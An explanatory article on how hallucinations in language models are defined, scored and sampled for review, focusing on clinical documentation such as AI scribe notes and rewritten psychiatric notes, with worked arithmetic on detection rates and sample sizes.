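# Defining and measuring the kinds of factual error language models make in a specific domain

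## What hallucination scores measure

Language models write text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece to what came before. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists invented legal precedents, falsehoods in news articles and a risk to life in radiology among the consequences of hallucination.

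Developers and buyers of language models often summarize factual errors in one generic score, which they compute the same way for medical notes, news summaries and trivia. A slower alternative is to have experts in one field read what a model produced there, name the kinds of error they find, and measure each kind separately. Whether that extra work is worth doing depends partly on which errors the generic scores already detect, and that depends on how people compute them.

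### Two tests for one statement

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to include false statements in general.

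Two different tests are mixed up in this history. Faithfulness is agreement of an output with the source text that the model received. Factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source. A statement can pass one and fail the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One model's summary included "2016". The year is right, so it passes the test of factuality, but nothing in the article supports it, so it fails the test of faithfulness. (The journalist's own summary had the year in it too.)

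An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document, which supports the false answer "Mars".

Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as hallucinations. *TRUE* (2022), which compares 12 automatic measures on 11 datasets, considers only whether a text is consistent with its source. It excludes real-world truth on the ground that judging it depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs. Bang and colleagues count output that conflicts with the input or the training data. Under their definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 is wrong but has not hallucinated if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer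 Games, whereas the broad definition above counts this error as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination depends on three choices, often unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while one on open-ended question answering might call it correct. So a hallucination rate means little until someone states the reference, which is the record, document or body of knowledge used to judge the model's output.

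### Five ways to compute a score

**Word overlap.** The method that requires the fewest resources counts words. In its simplest version, from *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), the score is the share of the output's words that are missing from the source. A more common measure is ROUGE, which researchers built to grade summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Studies of question answering often treat an answer with a low score as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which criticizes this practice, uses the usual cut-off of 0.3.

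Word-overlap scoring compares the words of an answer with those of a reference text, without taking account of meaning. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, as does the reference's only word. The harmonic mean of 1/6 and 1 is 2/7, or 0.29, so the correct answer is counted as a hallucination. Now suppose the reference is "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon" and the model writes the same sentence with Buzz Aldrin's name. Seven of the nine words match, so the false answer scores 0.78 and passes. Length alone can also decide the result. For one model in *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below the cut-off, whether they were right or wrong.

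**Entailment.** An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To score faithfulness, evaluators use the source as the first text and the output as the second. The simpler version of *SummaC* (2021), as *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) describes it, splits the source and the summary into sentences, scores every pair, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores.

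This method handles paraphrase much better than word counting does, and it needs no reference answer. But it doesn't detect errors in the source, and it may miss support that comes only from two source sentences taken together. Long sources are also a problem. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) points out that most training data for entailment models pair a statement with only one or a few sentences, while real sources are much longer, and that the models still tend to rely on shared words.

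The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that uses a trained detector to compare summaries with their sources. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law and medicine. The detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The same rule applies to every subject. A summary with one error and a summary with six count the same in the rate, provided both score below 0.5.

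**Claim checking.** A sentence can be half right, which is where Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, begin. They break an answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check every claim against a knowledge source. For an answer $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

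where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts that it answered. Min and colleagues tested this on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. The ChatGPT of the time made about 35 claims per biography and scored 58%.

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim matters equally. They chose biographies because the first two assumptions hold reasonably well there. Those two hold less well for a claim about what a line of court decisions implies, and the third is doubtful in nearly every domain. A claim missing from a page may also still be true. When Min and colleagues reread 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that three were mislabeled, typically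 because the fact was absent from the person's own Wikipedia page. The score also measures only what the answer contains, so a model that writes less and leaves out the hard parts may score higher.

The methods so far all need a reference to compare the answer with. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead measures how consistent a model's answers are, on the theory that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary between attempts. The method gives the model the same prompt 20 more times. In one variant, a language model then judges whether each new answer supports a given sentence of the original. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average.

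Farquhar and colleagues refine the idea by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, with two answers in the same group when each entails the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. In the simplest variant this is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. In one of their examples, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. If ten answers split six to four, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, it is 0, even if they are all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is for arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *SAC3* (2023) aims to catch some of these systematic errors by rewording the question and putting it to a second model, which works only if the second model does not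 make the same mistake.

The last method is to have a language model act as a **judge** of the response. The software company Arize supplies a ready-made judge that compares a response with the context the model was working from, and returns 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. Arize warns in its documentation that this judge is not for checking general knowledge. A companion tool, Arize's *Hallucination*, takes the whole conversation as its only source of truth and scores in the opposite direction, with 1 for a hallucination. In the sample case, a policy lookup in the conversation returns a refund window of 30 days from delivery. The customer asks about electronics, and the assistant answers 90 days. The judge should mark this as hallucinated even if the shop's real policy on electronics is 90 days, because no such policy appears in the transcript.

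A judge can assess meaning, and its instructions are easy to change. Arize recommends adapting them to the intended use. With the default instructions, the judge answers one general question with a binary label. How well these methods agree with experts varies a good deal by method and field.

Hallucination rates also differ in what they divide by. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures something very different from Vectara's. In a version of its test from October 2026, the rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 15/20, or 75%. A model that gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 30/60, or 50%. The second model scores better despite giving twice as many wrong answers, which is reasonable if the aim is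 to measure whether a model declines questions it can't answer.

### General-purpose taxonomies

Researchers have long known that a single score combines different kinds of error, and they have sorted hallucinations into types. The oldest division still in wide use comes from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the source. For example, a model called Sadiq Khan the "former London mayor" when the article described him only as a candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that isn't in the source, such as the year 2016. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were factually wrong. Bang and colleagues keep both terms but redefine "extrinsic" to mean conflict with the training data.

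Later schemes use finer categories. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines 11 types of hallucination under two headings, faithfulness and factuality, including contradiction with the input, baseless information, omission of information, errors in recalling a fact, and invented entities. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) covers a wider range and lists "legal inaccuracies" as a single entry.

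Almost all of these types describe how a statement relates to its reference, such as contradicting it or going beyond it. None are domain categories, which describe what went wrong in the work. A wrong drug dose and a wrong day of the week both contradict the input, but a hospital would want to know which of the two errors it has. Xu and colleagues assembled their types from earlier research, then had a language model insert errors of each type into correct texts to make training data. A scheme made this way covers errors that researchers had already named, but it may miss one that occurs only in, say, discharge letters.

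The general error types are still useful. A scheme that separates omission from contradiction is more informative than most of the scores above, and "wrong dose" can be a subtype of "contradiction with the input".

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Any score with a cut-off works as a detector that flags some of the items. To find out how well it works, people check the same items by hand and compare the results. The counts here are invented and cover 1,000 statements, 100 of which are wrong.

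| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real errors that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of error-free items that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors (80 of 170, or 47%). More than half of the flags are false, even though sensitivity and specificity both look high.

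Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements are wrong, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 8 real errors and 99 correct statements, and precision drops to about 7%. A precision figure from one collection of texts is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. This matters for rare errors, which in medicine can be the ones people most want to catch.

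Every item in the table is a statement that the model made. Something the model left out has no row or column.

### One note with three errors

Take an invented case. A doctor's record of a visit reads:

> Woman, 71, retired librarian. Cough and fever for four days. Takes warfarin, 3 mg once a day. Allergic to penicillin. Chest X-ray today, back on Friday.

A model turns it into a note for the next doctor:

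> A 71-year-old woman, a retired teacher, has had a cough and a fever for four days. She takes warfarin, 8 mg once a day. She has a chest X-ray today and returns on Friday.

The note has three errors. The warfarin dose is wrong, and too much of this blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. Some patients do take 8 mg, so the note doesn't look odd. The occupation is also wrong, but that hardly matters. The penicillin allergy is missing, and the next doctor may well want to treat the patient's cough and fever with a penicillin.

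One way to score the note is to check its claims against the record. The note makes ten claims: woman, 71, retired teacher, cough for four days, fever for four days, takes warfarin, 8 mg, once a day, X-ray today, back on Friday. The record supports all but the dose and the occupation, so the score is 0.8. Correcting either error alone raises the score to 0.9, even though the two corrected notes differ enormously in severity, meaning how much harm an error could do if someone acted on it. A yes-or-no judge that works as intended also misses this difference, because it marks the original note as unfaithful and does the same after the dose is corrected, since the occupation is still wrong.

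Correcting both errors would raise the score to 1.0, even though the note would still leave out the allergy. Adding the allergy to the original note would raise its score from 8/10 to 9/11, or 0.82, the same increase as for any other true detail from the visit.

*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) uses word overlap in both directions, flagging words in the output that are missing from the source and words in the source that are missing from the output. On this note, the second check would flag "allergic" and "penicillin", but also "librarian". On the transcript of a real consultation, it would flag most of the small talk. Notes are supposed to leave things out. Whether an omission is an error depends on what the next doctor will need to know, and word overlap can't take that into account.

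## Choosing which outputs to read and what counts as an error

Someone who knows the work has to judge what belongs in a doctor's note, but can't read every note. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that the doctors checked 356 of the 7,545 notes it drafted. The errors the doctors found depend on which notes they read and what they compared each note with.

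### Real use and invented prompts

Outputs from real use are the best place to start, because they come from the situations the model will face. The Davis team asked each doctor to check ten notes from their own visits on each of two days, enough to cover most of a day's outpatients. The sample was still somewhat skewed, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and most checked fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the keener ones are probably overrepresented.

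A team that has no users yet, or no permission to read patients' records, has to invent its inputs. *AI Evals*, a collection of advice by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, warns that a model asked only for "test queries" will produce repetitive ones. It recommends listing the ways inputs vary and writing about 20 combinations by hand. For a scribe, one combination might be a cardiology follow-up with a talkative patient whose daughter answers half the questions. A model can then produce more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each one into a prompt.

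Invented inputs can reveal an error, but not how common it is. *AI Evals* adds that they tend to miss the quirks of specialised documents such as medical records and legal filings. This is a serious weakness, because errors do the most harm in these fields.

A test in Ontario shows that a few invented cases can expose errors in many tools. Staff tried 20 AI scribes that the province approved for doctors to buy, using two simulated consultations for each, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine made things up, such as referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, as Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports. The findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

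That is good evidence that scribes on the market made these errors, but weak evidence about any one product. A scribe that invents something in one note out of ten would still invent nothing in two consultations 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

A sample of outputs needs variety as well as size, because errors cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models thousands of versions of the same school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Testing only halves and thirds would have made the model seem far more reliable than it was.

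Similarly, one Davis clinic note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. That error can only occur when someone else's medication comes up during the visit, so a sample without such visits can't contain it.

### Random and targeted samples

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. A targeted sample favours outputs that look likely to contain errors, such as those from unusually long sessions, those users complained about, or those an automatic detector flagged. Targeting saves time, but each of these signals misses some errors. *AI Evals* points out that complaints miss whatever users don't report, and that a detector favours the kinds of problems it can already find.

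*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) illustrates the second problem. The paper tested a system on 1,500 repair claims, scored the results with a judge model, and examined the 81 cases that scored below 0.8. Many of these were only differences in wording or level of detail, not errors. Reading low-scoring cases can reveal the judge's false alarms, but not the errors it scored highly.

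A targeted sample also can't give the overall error rate by itself. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 notes have a wrong dose, a rate of 1%. Reviewers read only the 500 notes that mention a change of medication and find 60 of the wrong doses. The error rate in those 500 notes is 12%, which is 12 times the rate across all the hospital's notes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, gives hallucination rates on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI states that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects error rates on user-flagged conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

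Such sets are meant for comparing models, and OpenAI reports that the larger of its two August models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. But the flagged conversations are ones where earlier models had already failed, so a comparison favors the newer model if the older one was among those that failed.

Reviewers can estimate the true error rate from a targeted sample if they know how likely each output was to be selected. Suppose the hospital's reviewers also read 475 of the other 9,500 notes, drawn at random. That is one note in 20, so each error they find there counts as 20. On average they will find two of the remaining 40 errors, which count as 40. Adding the 60 errors from the targeted notes gives the correct total of 100 errors in 10,000 notes. Kim and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this weighting. Weighting doesn't work for complaints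 alone, because an error that users never report can't be selected.

*AI Evals* recommends including some randomly chosen outputs in every batch, so that reviewers can still find problems that their signals miss. Reviewers should also record which outputs were chosen at random, so that these can be separated from the rest later.

### How many outputs to read

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, suggest collecting about 100 varied traces, where a trace is the complete record of one user's session. A person should read at least the first 30 without help from AI and write free-form notes on anything that seems wrong. An AI agent can then search the rest for similar problems, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar delay the agent because its early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar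 with the product would recognise. The person should keep reading, past 100 traces if necessary, until new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones.

This advice is practitioners' judgement. *AI Evals*, the source of the advice, says it contains "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", and Husain and Shankar cite no experiment comparing 100 traces with 50 or 300. Arithmetic can test part of the advice, though.

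Suppose a certain error occurs in a share $p$ of all outputs, and a reviewer draws $n$ of them at random. Each output is free of the error with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them are is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an error occurs in 1% of outputs, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no instance of it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. More generally, if an error occurs in a fraction $p$ of outputs, a random sample of $n$ misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the reviewer needs this probability to be at most 0.05, so $n \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. For small $p$, this is roughly $3/p$ outputs.

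| Share of outputs with the error | Chance of missing it in 30 | Chance of missing it in 100 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 2,995 |

By this measure, the advice is sound for common errors. A sample of 30 outputs will almost certainly include an error that occurs in 10% of all outputs, and a sample of 100 will almost certainly include one that occurs in 5%. But a sample of 100 is unreliable for errors that occur in less than about 1% of outputs, because it is too likely to miss them.

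The table is also optimistic, because its figures hold only if the reader recognises the error every time it appears. If the reader notices it only 80% of the time, an error in 1% of outputs is noticed in only 0.8% of them, and the chance of missing it in 100 outputs rises to 45%. However, Husain and Shankar recommend a varied sample, not a purely random one, and this can give a better chance of finding the error than the table shows if the sample happens to vary in whatever causes it.

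Husain and Shankar's rule is to stop reading when nothing new appears, an idea borrowed from interview research, where it is called theoretical saturation. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a fixed version that some researchers use, in which they conduct, for example, ten interviews and then stop once three more in a row add nothing new. Three would be far too few for model outputs, because an undiscovered error that occurs in 10% of outputs has a 73% chance of not appearing in three random outputs. An error that occurs in 1% of outputs has a 74% chance of not appearing even in 30.

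A more careful reader could finish by reading a fresh random batch of outputs, with the batch size chosen in advance. If 59 new outputs contain no new kind of error, the reader can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of outputs contain a kind not yet seen. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 new outputs, again with no new kind of error.

van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, simulated the question for interviews and documents. The simulation used 1,100 imaginary populations, each with 5,000 sources holding up to 101 different pieces of information, and counted how many sources a researcher had to consult to see every piece at least once. The number depended much more on how often the pieces occurred than on how many there were. When they were rare, random selection could take over 4,000 sources. A researcher who consulted only sources that added something new needed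 about 50 or fewer.

The second figure is weak support for targeting when checking medical notes, because the simulation didn't count sources that it discarded for adding nothing new. An interviewer might be able to do something similar by talking to people beforehand. But someone checking a medical note usually has to read it to find out whether it contains a new error, so discarding it afterwards saves no work.

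A small sample can miss rare but dangerous errors, as the Davis results show. Doctors found hallucinations in 41 of the 356 notes (11.5%), so a much smaller sample would have caught some. But they gave the top severity rating, for a potential risk of serious and imminent harm, to hallucinations in only three notes (0.8%). At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no such note 43% of the time. If the three notes contained different kinds of error, each occurring in one note out of 356, the sample would miss any particular kind 75% of the time. Yet if the 0.8% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 64 of them would contain a hallucination of that severity.

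Finding no dangerous errors in 100 outputs is therefore not much reassurance, because the true rate could still be up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The main example in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares two versions of a model. Typically, 2,000 attempts produced no failures from either version, and it took a few hundred thousand to establish that one failed less often than the other. A reported zero therefore means little without the number of outputs checked, which is sometimes missing. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't give the number of test items for its hallucination test.

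Reichherzer and colleagues avoid most of that sampling by altering a model's word probabilities until the failure becomes common, then calculating the original rate from the altered one. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method requires access to two versions of the model and their full probabilities, which a hospital that buys a scribe is unlikely to have. It also can't discover new kinds of failure, because someone has to define the failure before it can be measured.

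To find rare, dangerous errors, reviewers have to search for them deliberately. Doctors can list in advance the mistakes that would worry them, then look for notes where those could occur, such as every note that mentions warfarin. This targeted sample will provide examples and help refine the definitions, while the random sample shows which errors are common and occasionally reveals one nobody had thought of. Neither sample has to be read all at once. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 new traces in every review cycle, typically every two to four weeks. Three random batches of 100 would reach the 299 in the table, provided the product hadn't changed in the meantime.

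### What to check the outputs against

There are three main candidates for the reference, and each makes different errors visible.

**A source document** is the obvious reference to check against when the model worked from one. *VeriFact* (2025) checks clinical text against the patient's health record. The record supported most of what a model had written from it, but less of what people had written, because they had also drawn on other information. A test of faithfulness to the source counts such additions as errors even when they are true, and it does not catch mistakes copied from the source.

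Checking answers against **facts about the world** suits questions that come without a document. OpenAI's grading model, for instance, has access to the web when checking for factual errors. A web search can confirm the usual dose range of a drug, but not what a particular patient takes.

**Professional authority** means guidelines, statutes, court decisions, or the judgement of a qualified person. In the Davis survey, doctors said whether the draft left out information that they would have included. Professional authority is the only one of the three that deals properly with omissions, such as the missing penicillin allergy in the earlier example. But two doctors may want different things in a note, and a doctor checking from memory can forget what was said, although half of the checks at Davis took place within about four hours of the visit.

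Reviewers can check a claim against more than one reference. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) accepts a claim only if the input supports it and it is medically sound. Whichever references they choose, reviewers should write down how to judge a claim when two references disagree. For example, if the doctor says one dose aloud and the chart gives another, a note that repeats the doctor's words is faithful to the conversation but may be dangerous.

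*AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed list of criteria before reading the outputs, because reviewers busy ticking off items overlook problems that aren't on the list. Reviewers can still agree first on which reference to check facts against, without deciding in advance what kinds of error they will find.

The reference also determines who is competent to judge. Anyone can see that a transcript says "librarian" and the note says "teacher". It takes some medical vocabulary to know that "emesis" means vomiting, and a clinician to say whether a diagnosis follows from the symptoms. *AI Evals* recommends giving one expert in the field the final say, such as a lawyer for legal documents. This is quick and keeps the labels consistent, but any kind of error that expert overlooks goes unlabeled. People without the expertise can still notice some problems, such as a chatbot never asking what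 a vague question means.

### When an inference counts as an error

Doctors translate what patients tell them into medical terms and draw conclusions from it, and a model that writes their notes will do the same. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the research team at the company Augnito, shows how much a hallucination rate depends on whether those conclusions count as errors. The study covers SOAP notes, which record a visit in four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment, and the plan.

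The Augnito team took 100 anonymised consultation transcripts from a range of specialties and had a language model write a note for each. A judge model then compared the claims in each note with the facts in the transcript, under two sets of rules. The strict judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated if nobody had directly said it. The looser judge had to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It could also look up medical terms, and it checked each claim against facts from all four parts of the note. Human annotators also judged the notes.

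For the same notes, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2% as measured by the strict judge, 9.1% by the looser judge, and 10.4% by the human annotators.

One of the patients has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and takes ibuprofen almost every day. The doctor orders tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen, and starts a drug to protect the stomach. These are some of the claims on which the two judges disagreed:

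| Claim in the note | What the transcript contains | Strict judge | Looser judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Some nausea, no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms and tests, but no diagnosis | Hallucinated | Supported |
| In no acute distress | No such statement | Hallucinated | Supported |
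| Consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of a referral | Hallucinated | Supported |

The strict judge is wrong about the first two claims, since the note and the transcript mean the same thing. The other three are inferences or additions, and whether they are errors depends on the rule. The study lists ten reversed verdicts for this patient, five of each kind. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore reflects both a fix to a judge that was too literal and a more generous definition of what is correct. The study introduced the new rules, the look-ups and the wider checking together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

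We have good reason to accept some inferences. The note for this patient says that any treatment for the bacterium should avoid penicillin. Nobody said so in the consultation, but the patient is allergic to penicillin and the standard treatment includes a drug related to it. Training a model to score well with the strict judge might teach it to leave out such useful remarks.

But a looser rule can also excuse real errors. Ontario's auditor counted referrals and blood tests as fabrications if nobody had mentioned them, while the Augnito judge accepts an unmentioned referral because it follows standard care. The study's rules are also inconsistent. They require the judge to flag any test or procedure missing from the transcript, but the study treats an unmentioned blood test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes as a valid inference. The rules also allow "in no acute distress" if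 the patient's vital signs are normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

The full note has more details of this sort. It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions. It also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. At half a pack a day, the figure would be 7.5. A generous reader might let these details through because they look like the ordinary contents of a note.

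A note may also contain an inference the doctor did not make. In a trial of scribes in outpatient clinics, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, one doctor complained that the tool had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The note for the patient with stomach pain lists peptic ulcer disease without a "likely" or a question mark, although the doctor was still waiting for tests. The diagnosis is a reasonable guess, but the next doctor may take it as established.

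The looser judge and the human annotators flagged nearly the same share of claims, about a tenth, but not necessarily the same ones. The study doesn't describe the annotators' qualifications, though it acknowledges one doctor for checking the notes, and it doesn't name the model that wrote the notes or the one that judged them. Its figures are strong evidence that the definition of a hallucination can change the measured rate almost fourfold, but much weaker evidence that 9% is the true rate.

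Reviewers can wait to choose between the two rules if they mark each claim as stated, paraphrased, inferred, unsupported or contradicted, and note separately whether the doctor agrees with each inference. Anyone can then calculate a strict or a loose error rate from the same labels and see which claims account for the difference.

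## Turning notes on errors into named categories

Reviewers write notes on the errors they find, sort the notes into groups, and define each group clearly enough for someone else to recognise it. A clinic can then learn that its AI scribe confuses relatives or misreads prescriptions, which it couldn't learn from claims marked only "unsupported" or "contradicted".

The procedure comes from social science, where researchers have long used it to analyze interviews and documents. They call it grounded theory because they draw the categories from the material rather than from a hypothesis chosen in advance.

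### Open coding and axial coding

The work begins with open coding. A reviewer reads the outputs one by one and writes a free note on each error, before any categories exist. The invented clinic note from earlier might produce these:

- Warfarin 8 mg, but the record has 3 mg. Could cause a bleed.
- Retired teacher, but she was a librarian. Doesn't matter.
- Penicillin allergy left out. The next doctor might prescribe it.

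A reviewer who wrote only "hallucination" would have to read the output again later to find out what was wrong with it.

Axial coding then groups the notes into named categories, and there is usually more than one way to group them. Most general-purpose taxonomies would put the first two notes together because both describe a wrong detail. A safety officer would rather put the first with the third, because both errors could lead to harm from a drug. A developer might want to group by cause. For example, the allergy may be missing because the template has no heading for allergies, and making drug doses more accurate would not fix that.

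The best way to group errors depends on how the grouping will be used. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of AI agents by what would need repair: the system around the agents, the role of one agent, or the agents' knowledge of the task.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend that an expert in the field do the open coding, and suggest counting the notes in each category at the end. They also advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. This suits an agent that looks up the wrong customer and then gets everything else wrong as a result, but is much less suitable for a document with many unrelated errors. They allow reviewers to record every independent failure if they have time.

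### A study of 63 psychiatric notes

Patients in several countries can read the notes their doctors write about them, but psychiatrists' notes are often terse and full of abbreviations. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite such notes in plain, empathetic language. They then looked for errors the rewriting had introduced.

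The team screened 107 notes and chose 63, written by 19 psychiatrists in the outpatient units of one hospital in Brandenburg, Germany. They chose a varied set, with short and long notes by junior and senior doctors. They replaced identifying details, translated the notes into English with software, and had two people check each translation. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote each note once, with instructions to include only information and judgements that the original stated explicitly.

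Three psychiatrists compared the rewritten notes with the originals. They first wrote open codes for whatever had gone wrong, then grouped the codes into broader themes and discussed them until they agreed on five categories. Two of the categories have subtypes, so there are seven kinds of error in all. The psychiatrists also counted each kind in 20 of the 63 notes, chosen at random.

| Kind of error | Original | Rewritten note | Errors | Notes affected (of 20) |
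|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical misinterpretation: terms | No suicidality | Patient expresses no suicidal thoughts | 14 | 12 |
| Clinical misinterpretation: symptoms | Patient feels that she sleeps, but doesn't watch the clock | Patient feels that she doesn't sleep | 15 | 9 |
| Attribution | Patient finds it hard to set boundaries with her mother | Patient's father finds it hard | 10 | 8 |
| Content distortion: speculation | Family doctor is going on vacation | This may affect the patient's care | 55 | 19 |
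| Content distortion: emotionalising | Patient apologises for a missed appointment | Patient also expresses regret | 13 | 7 |
| Abbreviations and terminology | "n3", a pack size | Three times a day | 12 | 10 |
| Structure and syntax | No longer takes paracetamol to harm herself | Reads as if she has stopped a prescribed medicine | 15 | 11 |

The 20 notes contained 134 errors, an average of 6.7 per note, and 41% of the errors were speculation. On average, a note contained 3.8 of the seven kinds of error. A reviewer who recorded only the first error in each note would have recorded at most 20 of the 134.

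In the most serious example, a psychiatrist wrote "No suicidality", and the model changed this to say that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". In psychiatry, suicidality includes intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts, but the rewrite mentions only thoughts. It also replaces the psychiatrist's conclusion with a report of what the patient expressed. A patient who had recently attempted suicide but didn't mention any suicidal thoughts would fit the rewrite but not the original.

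An entailment model could easily miss this error, because "no suicidality" does imply no suicidal thoughts. But the rewrite loses the rest of the original's meaning, and recognizing that this matters takes some knowledge of psychiatry.

The abbreviation errors could also do harm. One original note contained "Escitalopram 20mg n3", where "n3" is a German code for a pack size. The model wrote that the prescription was for 20 mg three times a day, which would be 60 mg of the antidepressant, three times the usual maximum. The translation had left the code unchanged in an otherwise English note, so the model might have done better with the German text.

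Another of the study's examples may be in the wrong category. The model changed "psychotherapy" to "physical therapy", and Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues attribute this to a misreading of "PT". But the original text they quote has "psychotherapy" spelled out. If the model read that text, it made some other kind of mistake.

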